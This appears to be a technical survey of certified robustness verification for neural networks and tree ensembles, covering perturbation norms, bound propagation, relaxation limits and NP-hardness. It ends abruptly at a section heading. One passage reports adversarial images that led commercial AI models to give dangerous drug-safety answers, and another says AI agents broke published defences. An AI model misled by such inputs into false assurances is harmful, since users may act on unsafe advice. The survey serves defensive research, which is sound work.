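# Certified robustness for neural networks and tree ensembles: what can be verified, at what cost, and where the guarantees stop

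## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A robustness certificate is a proof that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's decision. Each certificate covers one trained classifier, one input and one stated set of changes, and it holds against every attack within that set, including attacks not yet invented. Most research on certified robustness has focused on neural networks, the models used for image recognition and text processing. A smaller body of work covers ensembles of decision trees, which are common for tabular data, especially in finance.

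Certified robustness grew out of a security problem. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certifiable networks, traces it to two independent discoveries. One group showed that an attacker could evade a classifier by adding a small, deliberately computed change to the input. Another found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that looks ordinary to a person but that the model misclassifies.

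### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that turns a list of numbers x, the features, into one score per class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. In MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, the features of each image are 784 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and there are ten scores, one per digit.

A ReLU network computes its scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces every negative result with zero. This last step applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The final layer omits this step, and its results are the scores.

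A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble runs many trees on the same input and combines their leaf values. Boosted trees add the values and random forests average them, as Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. Suppose a lender uses two trees and approves a loan if their sum is positive. One tree gives −0.6 if yearly income is at most 40 thousand and +0.5 otherwise; the other gives +0.3 if debts are at most 10 thousand and −0.4 otherwise. An applicant with an income of 41 thousand and debts of 5 thousand scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and gets the loan. With an income of 40 thousand, the same applicant scores −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3 and is rejected. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, whereas the scores of a ReLU network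 change continuously.

Adversarial images still work against large commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public models and techniques known for over a decade to alter images slightly, then submitted them to systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One altered image led a model to assure the user that a drug known to cause birth defects was safe in pregnancy. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or approve indecent images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

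A similar problem occurs with tabular data, though it is less visible. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees to estimate from cell measurements how likely a breast mass is to be malignant. They slightly raised one feature, the average number of concave points in the cell outlines, and held the other 31 fixed. The predicted likelihood fell sharply and then rose sharply again, although more concave points usually indicate a higher risk. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

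### The perturbation set

Proving robustness to small changes requires defining which changes count as small. The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs that a certificate covers, most often all points within some distance ε, the radius, of the original input. Four distances are in common use. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature, the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of features that change. With two features, the ℓ∞ set is a square around the input, the ℓ2 set is a disc, and the ℓ1 set is a diamond.

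The choice of norm determines which changes a certificate covers. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2, 78.4 in ℓ1 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 in all four. A certificate for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 therefore covers the first change but not the second.

The radius should also be small enough that the right answer stays the same throughout the set. Images usually leave room for this. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives typical ℓ∞ radii of about 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It puts the distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour of another class at about 0.737 and 0.212 respectively. Tabular data can leave less room. When Chandra and colleagues checked another tree model around 2,200 test points, they found 258 violations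 of robustness. In 35 of them, the training data contained both labels inside the perturbation set, so a change of decision was to be expected and a missing certificate there would not necessarily be a fault in the model. In 137, the nearby training examples all agreed, and in the remaining 86 there were too few of them to judge.

### Local robustness as a question about one number

Let B be the perturbation set around an input x that the model correctly assigns to class y. The model is locally robust at x if its decision is the same everywhere in B:

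argmax_j f_j(x′) = y for every x′ in B.

This is an infinite list of conditions, one for each point. The margin turns it into a single one. The margin at a point is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class,

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x′),

and it is positive exactly when the decision is correct. Local robustness therefore means that the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is positive:

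min_{x′ in B} m(x′) > 0.

For example, suppose a linear classifier with two features and two classes has margin m = 2x₁ − x₂. At the input (0.5, 0.4), the margin is 0.6. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε does best to lower x₁ by ε and raise x₂ by ε, which reduces the margin by 3ε. The minimum margin is therefore 0.6 − 3ε, and the decision is safe for every ε below 0.2. The limit is 0.6/√5, or about 0.27, in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ1, where the attacker does best to use the whole budget on x₁. For the lender's two trees, the minimum margin changes in a step instead. It stays at 0.8 as long as income and debts each move by less than 1 thousand, and drops to −0.3 as soon as a full thousand is allowed.

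For a ReLU network no such formula exists, and finding the exact minimum margin is NP-hard. But any positive lower bound on the minimum is enough for a proof. A method that proves the margin never falls below 0.05 has certified the input, even if the true minimum is much higher. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, sorts verification methods largely by whether they compute the exact minimum or only a bound.

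### Why surviving attacks proves nothing

An attack searches the perturbation set for a point with a negative margin. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error, moves the point back into the set if it has left, and repeats. A successful search shows that the model is not robust on that set, since one counterexample is enough. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because it has tried only a finite number of points from an effectively infinite set and may have got stuck. Attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial inputs, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

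*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Single papers have broken eight, nine, ten or thirteen of them at a time. Breaking a defence no longer always requires a specialist. In the conference version of the paper, an ensemble of AI agents built on 2025 models broke 37% of a collection of real published defences.

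Attack results are still informative, because they limit the truth from the other side. Two measurements matter here. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves local robustness at a given radius. The true robust accuracy lies between them:

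certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Maleki and Adibi give an unusually clean illustration. They took two small MNIST networks with the same architecture but different training, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. On one network PGD succeeded for 10% of the inputs, so at most 90% could be robust. A cheap verifier based on linear programming proved robustness for only 42%. With those two figures alone, the truth could lie almost anywhere. A tighter verifier, based on semidefinite programming, then proved 88%, at an average cost of about five and a half hours per input. Nearly all of the original gap had come from the looseness of the cheap proof and hardly any from weakness in the network. On the other network PGD succeeded for 12% of the inputs and the tighter verifier again proved 88%. There the bounds meet, and the true robust accuracy on those inputs is exactly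 88%. (Terminology varies: Maleki and Adibi apply the name "empirical robust accuracy" to the certified share, which invites confusion.)

These percentages mean little without the radius. The same two networks are level at a radius of 0.1, but at 0.25 Maleki and Adibi could certify 36% of inputs on one and 78% on the other.

The same bracketing works for a single input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, write r* for the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on r*, and every certificate gives a lower bound. A verifier that decides whether any change within a fixed radius ε alters the decision can also approximate r* by bisection, testing a smaller radius if one does and a larger radius if none does.

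### Sound, complete, deterministic, probabilistic

A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a perturbation set and returns one of three answers: "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if it never returns "robust" when the model is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "robust" or "not robust".

A certificate is a guarantee only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that is not robust. Completeness is worth little without soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it recognises every robust input, and points out that a plain attack meets this definition if the model is declared robust whenever the attack finds nothing. This procedure always reaches a verdict and never overlooks a robust input, but it issues false certificates whenever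 the attack is too weak to find an adversarial example that exists.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers builds this ordering into its scoring. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines each task as a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an answer of "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The time limit matters because a complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if given enough time, and one that hits the limit leaves its user no better informed than an incomplete verifier would.

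Incomplete verifiers are faster than complete ones but fail to certify some robust inputs. When one fails to certify an input, either the model is not robust there or the bound was too loose, and the result alone is not enough to tell which.

Certificates are either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate always holds if the verifier is sound. A probabilistic certificate comes from a procedure that draws random samples, and it has a small stated chance of error, such as 0.1%. This chance comes from the sampling and doesn't measure how likely an attack is. At 0.1%, if the model is not robust at some input, the procedure wrongly certifies that input in at most one run in a thousand, no matter how an attacker chose it.

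### Robust, certifiable and correct

Robustness is a property of the model, and certifiability is the ability to establish that property by computation. Brau and colleagues stress that the two are logically independent. A network trained with heavy augmentation may be very hard to fool and still offer no practical way to prove it. The MNIST network with 42% certified by one verifier and 88% by a more compute-intensive one comes close to this case, since a user with only the first verifier would have judged it fragile. For a linear classifier, the exact radius takes one division to compute, but it can still be small. If the input in the linear example moves to (0.5, 0.97), the margin is 0.03 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.01, so the certificate is of little use even though it is exact.

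A certificate also does not establish that the decision is right. The true label is unknown at run time, so the proof can only concern the class that the model has chosen. If the model is wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong class throughout the neighbourhood. A classifier that gives every input the same class is robust at every radius, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a model of this kind to argue that a certificate by itself is no evidence of security. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. Certified accuracy guards against these problems on a test set by counting only certified inputs that the model also classifies correctly, but it cannot do so for a new input whose label is unknown.

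The guarantee is also local. Proofs at ten thousand test images establish nothing about the next image, which needs its own proof. Global robustness is a much stronger property because it must hold at every possible input. No useful classifier on continuous data can be globally robust in the literal sense, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. An admissions rule with a cut-off grade, for example, has to treat some nearly identical applicants differently. Cullen and colleagues describe a way around this, in which the model abstains in a strip between the classes that is too wide for any permitted change to cross.

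### The families of methods

Five families of methods produce nearly all certificates. Bound propagation computes the range of possible values layer by layer through a network. Exact search splits the problem into cases until each one is decided. Lipschitz methods bound how much the network can magnify a change in its input, and divide the margin by that bound. Randomized smoothing replaces the model with a majority vote of its predictions on noisy copies of the input. Tree methods need to check only finitely many combinations of leaves, because each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box in the input space.

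The families overlap in practice. For example, α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP 2026, runs bound propagation inside an exact search. For trees, Chen and colleagues compared an approximate method with an exact one on a boosted model of 200 trees for MNIST. The approximate method took 12.6 seconds per image, and the exact one took about ten minutes. For a neural network, the natural unit of computation is the forward pass, which computes the scores once.

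| Family | What it needs | Guarantee | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | A trained network, usable as it is | Deterministic, sound, incomplete | About a forward pass for the simplest bounds, much more for tighter ones |
| Exact search | A trained network, usually with ReLU units | Deterministic, sound, complete | Exponential in network size in the worst case |
| Lipschitz bounds | A network built to have a small, known Lipschitz constant | Deterministic, sound, incomplete | One forward pass |
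| Random smoothing | Almost any classifier, which the vote then replaces | Probabilistic, incomplete | One forward pass for each of many noisy copies |
| Tree methods | A decision tree or tree ensemble | Deterministic and sound; complete in the exact versions | Linear in size for a single tree; exponential in the worst case for exact answers on ensembles |

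## How can cheap bounds prove a neural network robust?

A positive lower bound on the margin is enough to certify robustness, and a verifier can compute a lower bound without searching the perturbation set. It starts with a simple description of all permitted inputs and carries it through the network, enlarging it where necessary so that it still covers every value the network could produce. The smallest margin this description allows is a lower bound on the true margin. The description, called a relaxation, is simpler than the true set of outputs but also larger, so the bound is valid but may be too low to prove robustness.

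A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how this works and where it goes wrong. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂,

where m is the margin. This network is robust on the whole square. When both units are positive, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5.

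### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value the network computes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that IBP requires the least computation of any incomplete verifier. If a layer computes z = Wv + b and the limits on v have midpoint c and half-width r, then the limits on z have midpoint Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU turns the limits [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

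In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ both range over [0, 2]. The lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

Each of these intervals is exact, but the last layer introduces an error by adding them as if h₁ and h₂ could both be 2 at once. They can't, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1. Intervals don't record that two units share an input. In a deeper network the error accumulates, because each later layer starts from limits that are already too wide.

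The same error can occur between the class scores. Suppose the example's correct-class score is 2.5 + h₁ and a rival score is 2h₁ + h₂. Bounding the two scores separately gives a lower bound on the margin of 2.5 − 6 = −3.5. Subtracting them first cancels one h₁ and raises the bound to −1.5. Verifiers therefore usually build the subtraction into the last layer's weights and bound the margin directly.

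### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation replaces the constant limits with linear functions of the input, which keep track of the inputs that neurons share. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a version called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Another group developed DeepPoly. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe it as mathematically identical to CROWN.

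A layer of weights is already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the unit simply passes z on. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. Both cases are linear and lose nothing. The difficulty is the unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, whose graph has a bend inside the range. CROWN encloses the graph between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

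The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is linear in the layer before, and the verifier repeats the step until only the input is left. At that point it has a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the perturbation set. The minimum of this function over all points within distance ε of x₀ has a closed form:

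a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖\*,

where ‖a‖\* is the sum of the absolute coefficients for an ℓ∞ set, their Euclidean length for ℓ2, and the largest absolute coefficient for ℓ1.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both hidden units have negative coefficients in the margin, so both take their upper lines:

m ≥ 2.5 − ((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

The x₂ terms cancel, which does not happen with intervals, and the bound improves from −1.5 to −0.5. It is still negative, so the answer is still "unknown". The remaining error comes from the gap between the upper lines and the ReLUs. At x = (1, 0), both units receive 1 and output 1, but their upper lines give 1.5. At x = (1, 1), the first line is exact and the second gives 1 where the true output is 0. Everywhere along the edge x₁ = 1, the two gaps add up to 1, the difference between the true minimum of 0.5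 and the computed bound of −0.5.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs these limits for every ReLU. It gets them by treating each hidden unit as if it were the output and running the same backward computation. CROWN therefore takes far more computation than intervals. For m layers of n units, Zhang and colleagues give its running time as O(m²n³), while a forward pass takes about mn² multiplications. CROWN is still practical, taking about 3.6 seconds per image on one processor core for an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, and about a minute for networks with more than 10,000 units. The method also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the two lines, which takes about 20% more time.

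The fast bounds certified only small radii. On that MNIST network, the average certified ℓ∞ radius against one randomly chosen wrong class was 0.00997, about a tenth of the 0.1 that is typical for MNIST.

### Choosing the lower slope

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give tighter bounds. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, made the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues found that this change alone raised certified radii by 19% to 26% on their larger networks.

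The smallest area is not always the best choice for a given margin. Take one input x in [−1, 1] and the margin

m = 0.7 + ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x + 1).

The second unit's input is never negative, so its output is x + 1, and the margin simplifies to 0.2 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x. The true minimum of the margin is 0.2, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives 0.2 + (α − 0.5)x, whose minimum is 0.2 − |α − 0.5|. CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives a bound of −0.3, as does α = 0. Setting α = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.2, so the proof succeeds.

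α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced, searches for good slopes automatically. It computes the bound for some starting slopes, follows the gradient towards a higher bound, moves any slope that leaves [0, 1] back into that range, and repeats. Since every intermediate choice is sound, the search can stop at any time without risking a false certificate.

An alternative is to solve the whole relaxation with a linear programming solver, which finds the best bound the relaxation allows. For fixed limits l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the solver. But α-CROWN can do better than a standard linear program, because the limits on later layers depend on the slopes chosen in earlier ones. Improving those slopes narrows the limits, and narrower limits give tighter lines. A linear program must treat the limits as fixed, since making them variables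 would make the problem non-linear. Xu and colleagues report that the gradient search, which runs on graphics processors, can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

None of this helps with the two-neuron example. Only upper lines enter its bound, and the upper line has no free slope to optimise.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Given only the range of its input, the tightest convex relaxation of a single unstable ReLU is the triangle bounded by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. In the example, the point x = (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 lies inside both triangles, so even solving this relaxation exactly gives −0.5. A better algorithm can't improve on this result if it still relaxes each neuron separately.

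*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that this limit applies to a whole class of methods. Some researchers had relaxed the network directly, as above, while others had worked with the dual problem, in which any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. The tightest bound either approach can reach is the one given by the best convex relaxation of each ReLU.

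Salman and colleagues computed the ceiling to find out how much it matters in practice. They solved separate linear programs to find the tightest limits on every hidden unit, then solved the final program exactly. This took more than 22 CPU-years in total on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the result with a fast method of the CROWN type, with the PGD attack, and with an exact solver limited to one hour per input. The table shows the results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in three ways. The figures are shares of the test set, converted here from error rates.

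| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Certified by fast linear bounds | Certified by the best single-neuron relaxation | Certified by the exact solver | Correct after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| On linear bounds | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

In the first two rows, the enormous computation certified about ten points more than the fast method but still missed many inputs that the exact solver proved robust, a gap of 27 points in the second row. The exact solver ran out of time on some inputs there, so the true gap may be larger. Similarly, for networks trained in the first two ways, the certified radii on ten MNIST images were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack.

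In the third row, by contrast, all the methods give nearly the same results. That network was trained with the same kind of bound that was later used to certify it. How loose a relaxation is therefore depends on the network as well as the method, which is the basis of certified training.

α-CROWN does not escape this barrier. It can beat a linear program with poor limits on the hidden units, but Salman and colleagues optimised those limits too.

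### What can be expressed exactly

The barrier applies to a network as given. Other theoretical work asks whether a network can always be rewritten to compute the same function while making easily computed bounds exact. With interval bounds this is not always possible, even for a function as simple as |x|. Writing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives an interval upper bound of 2 on [−1, 1], where the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues cite a proof that no ReLU network computing |x| has exact interval bounds on every range. Linear bounds can be exact on every range. On [−1, 1], for example, the upper lines for the two ReLU terms are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1.

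Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions of one variable. Given a suitable network, intervals can be exact for every piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls. CROWN's lines and the triangle can also be exact for convex functions, which curve upwards. The triangle is exact for exponentially more of the networks that compute the same convex function than CROWN's lines are.

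The gain disappears with two or more inputs. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) in a way that makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box of inputs. For example, if the network computes it as y + ReLU(x − y) and both inputs lie in [0, 1], the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of the exact 1. The exact bound is easy to find without the relaxation. Since max(x, y) never decreases when an input rises, its largest value on any box is at the corner where both inputs are largest.

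Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, give an impossibility result closer to classification. For any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis cannot prove some true statement about the network's behaviour around those points. They prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with interval proofs of robustness at that radius. A robust classifier does exist for these points, because their neighbourhoods don't overlap.

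This result is compatible with an earlier theorem, summarised by Baader and colleagues, that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds accurate to within that tolerance. Both can hold because the earlier theorem concerns a network built to suit a given function and tolerance, whereas the result about three points is that, once a network is fixed, there is a statement about it that interval bounds cannot prove. Neither theorem rules out useful certificates from intervals or guarantees that ordinary training will find a network that has them.

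### Ways past the barrier

Salman and colleagues attribute part of the looseness in the bounds to using a separate range for each ReLU's input, which ignores how those inputs vary together. The main remedies restore some of that information but require more computation.

A verifier can get tighter bounds while still relaxing one neuron at a time if it considers the neuron's individual inputs, not only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea, and the two-neuron example shows why it works. Since x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is exact. The number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a practical verifier generates only those that improve the bound. In experiments, a fast algorithm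 built on these inequalities beat the best possible method restricted to triangle relaxations.

Multi-neuron constraints describe several ReLUs in a layer together. In the example, the possible pairs of inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which is smaller than the square given by their separate ranges. Over the diamond, h₁ + h₂ can never exceed 2, and this single joint constraint completes the proof. Over the square, treating the two neurons together would gain nothing, because their inputs would vary independently. Baader and colleagues show that multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable, using a single-layer network. However, a group of k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive units, and a layer of 1,000 units contains almost 500,000 pairs and about 166 million triples, so a verifier has to choose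 a few groups.

Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that every real output satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is one. A verifier can use it without calling a linear programming solver, by giving it a multiplier λ ≥ 0. Because 2 − h₁ − h₂ is never negative, subtracting λ times this quantity from the margin can only lower it:

m ≥ 2.5 − 2λ − (1 − λ)(h₁ + h₂).

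With λ = 0 this is the original problem, and the upper lines give a bound of −0.5. With λ = 0.5 they give 0, and with λ = 1 the hidden units disappear and the bound is 0.5. The verifier can tune λ by gradient steps, as it does the slopes. Finding useful cuts takes more computation. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS derives its cuts from branch and bound, the search that splits a problem into cases.

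Semidefinite relaxations start from the fact that h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = hz. They introduce a matrix of all products of pairs of variables, replace each product in the constraints with an entry of the matrix, and require the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every true matrix of products meets. This ties all the neurons together. In the example, write s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Adding the two quadratic equations gives

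s² + d² = 2(x₁s + x₂d) ≤ 2s + 2|d|,

which forces s ≤ 1 + √2. The basic semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this limit. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2.414, or about 0.09. That falls short of the true 0.5 but is enough for a certificate.

The semidefinite verifier took hours per input in the earlier MNIST comparison because its matrix is large, with 885 rows and 885 columns for a network with only 100 hidden units. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues reduce the running time by trying a linear programming verifier first and using the semidefinite one only on inputs that remain unproved. In one MNIST experiment, this cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes and raised the certified share from 22% to 36%. The share rose because the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some inputs that the linear programming verifier had already proved. Had it converged, it should have proved those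 inputs too, since it is the tighter method. Attacks showed that at most 48% of inputs could be certified, 12 percentage points more than the combined method achieved.

Other researchers try to get bounds as tight as those of semidefinite methods without solving the full matrix problem. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues describe first-order solvers that need less memory, and a method that extracts only the most useful linear inequalities from the semidefinite constraints, one layer at a time. A recent hybrid, SDP-CROWN, adds second-order constraints from the semidefinite relaxation to linear bound propagation. They report that it gives much tighter bounds than standard CROWN and still scales to deep networks.

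### How much the cheap bounds settle

The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that shows what the basic methods achieve by themselves. It first runs a PGD attack. If that finds no counterexample, it tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and it returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It never splits a problem into cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

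Almost half the winner's total is a high score for so simple a tool, but most of it came from the attack:

| | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Another 14 of its results, all on a synthetic benchmark built from logic puzzles, counted as incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

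The share of proofs that quickly computed bounds could produce varied greatly between benchmarks. On networks that classify malware, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and the winner 121. On small collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 and the winner 139. On image classifiers with millions of parameters, for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple proved none and the winner 266. Part of that last difference may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and had only about 100 seconds per instance.

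## What does an exact answer cost for a neural network?

A complete verifier resolves the inputs that fast bounds leave undecided by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. The time this takes is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time needed to compute one bound. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Some networks need only one case, while others of the same size need more than any computer could process.

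### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here takes a single forward pass. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The proof rewrites 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete, as a question about a network.

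A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", such as (a or b or not c). The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The number of true parts in this clause is s = a + b + (1 − c), and the clause fails only if s = 0. One ReLU unit detects the failure:

ReLU(1 − s) = ReLU(c − a − b).

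This is 1 when a = b = 0 and c = 1, and 0 for the other seven assignments. Summing one such unit per clause gives the number of failed clauses.

A network's inputs are real numbers, however, and this leaves a loophole. If every variable is ½, every clause has s = 1.5 and no unit detects a failure, whatever the formula. A second gadget closes the loophole by penalising such values. For x between 0 and 1, the expression

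x − ReLU(2x − 1)

equals x up to ½ and 1 − x from there on, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

Add all the clause units and one penalty per variable, and let the sum V be the margin of a classifier. V is never negative and is zero exactly at the assignments that satisfy the formula. Let the perturbation set be the box in which every variable ranges over [0, 1], which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point with all coordinates ½. The margin at that centre is positive because each penalty is ½. The classifier is therefore robust on the whole box exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so a program that quickly decided local robustness for every ReLU network would also decide 3-SAT quickly. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only one hidden layer of c + 2v units, so verifying even shallow networks can be hard.

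Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide robustness for every ReLU network in time polynomial in the network's size. This worst case includes networks built to encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't imply that a given image classifier is hard to verify. A counterexample to robustness is short and easy to check, but a proof of robustness may have to cover a very long list of cases, and no known proof method keeps proofs short for every robust network.

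VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark built from gadgets of this kind. Its 100 networks encode random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 instances within a limit of about 100 seconds per instance, even though a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments. This shows how poorly the worst case predicts running times, but not that the tools have overcome NP-completeness, since formulas of this size are easy for dedicated SAT solvers.

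### Searching for a contradiction

Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that combines logical search with a procedure for a branch of mathematics, in this case linear arithmetic. It describes a counterexample as a list of constraints: the input lies in the perturbation set, each layer follows its linear equations, each ReLU with input z outputs h = max(0, z), and the margin is not positive. If no values satisfy all of them, the model is robust on that set.

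Everything on the list except the ReLUs is linear, and the simplex method handles linear constraints well. Reluplex therefore begins by treating z and h as independent variables. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, looks for a pair with h ≠ ReLU(z), repairs it by changing one of the two, and repeats. It splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 only if the same pair repeatedly needs repair. Many units never need a split, because their exact behaviour doesn't affect the answer. Marabou, a broader verification framework from some of the same researchers, later succeeded Reluplex.

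NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, adds clause learning, a technique from SAT solving in which the solver records the reason for each contradiction it finds. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, so a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. If h₁ is inactive, this is impossible, because h₂ is at most 2. The solver records that h₁ must be active. By the same argument, h₂ must be active. But if both are active, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so the network is robust. In a larger network, the solver might record that units 3 and 17 cannot both be inactive, then skip that combination throughout the rest of the search.

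### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

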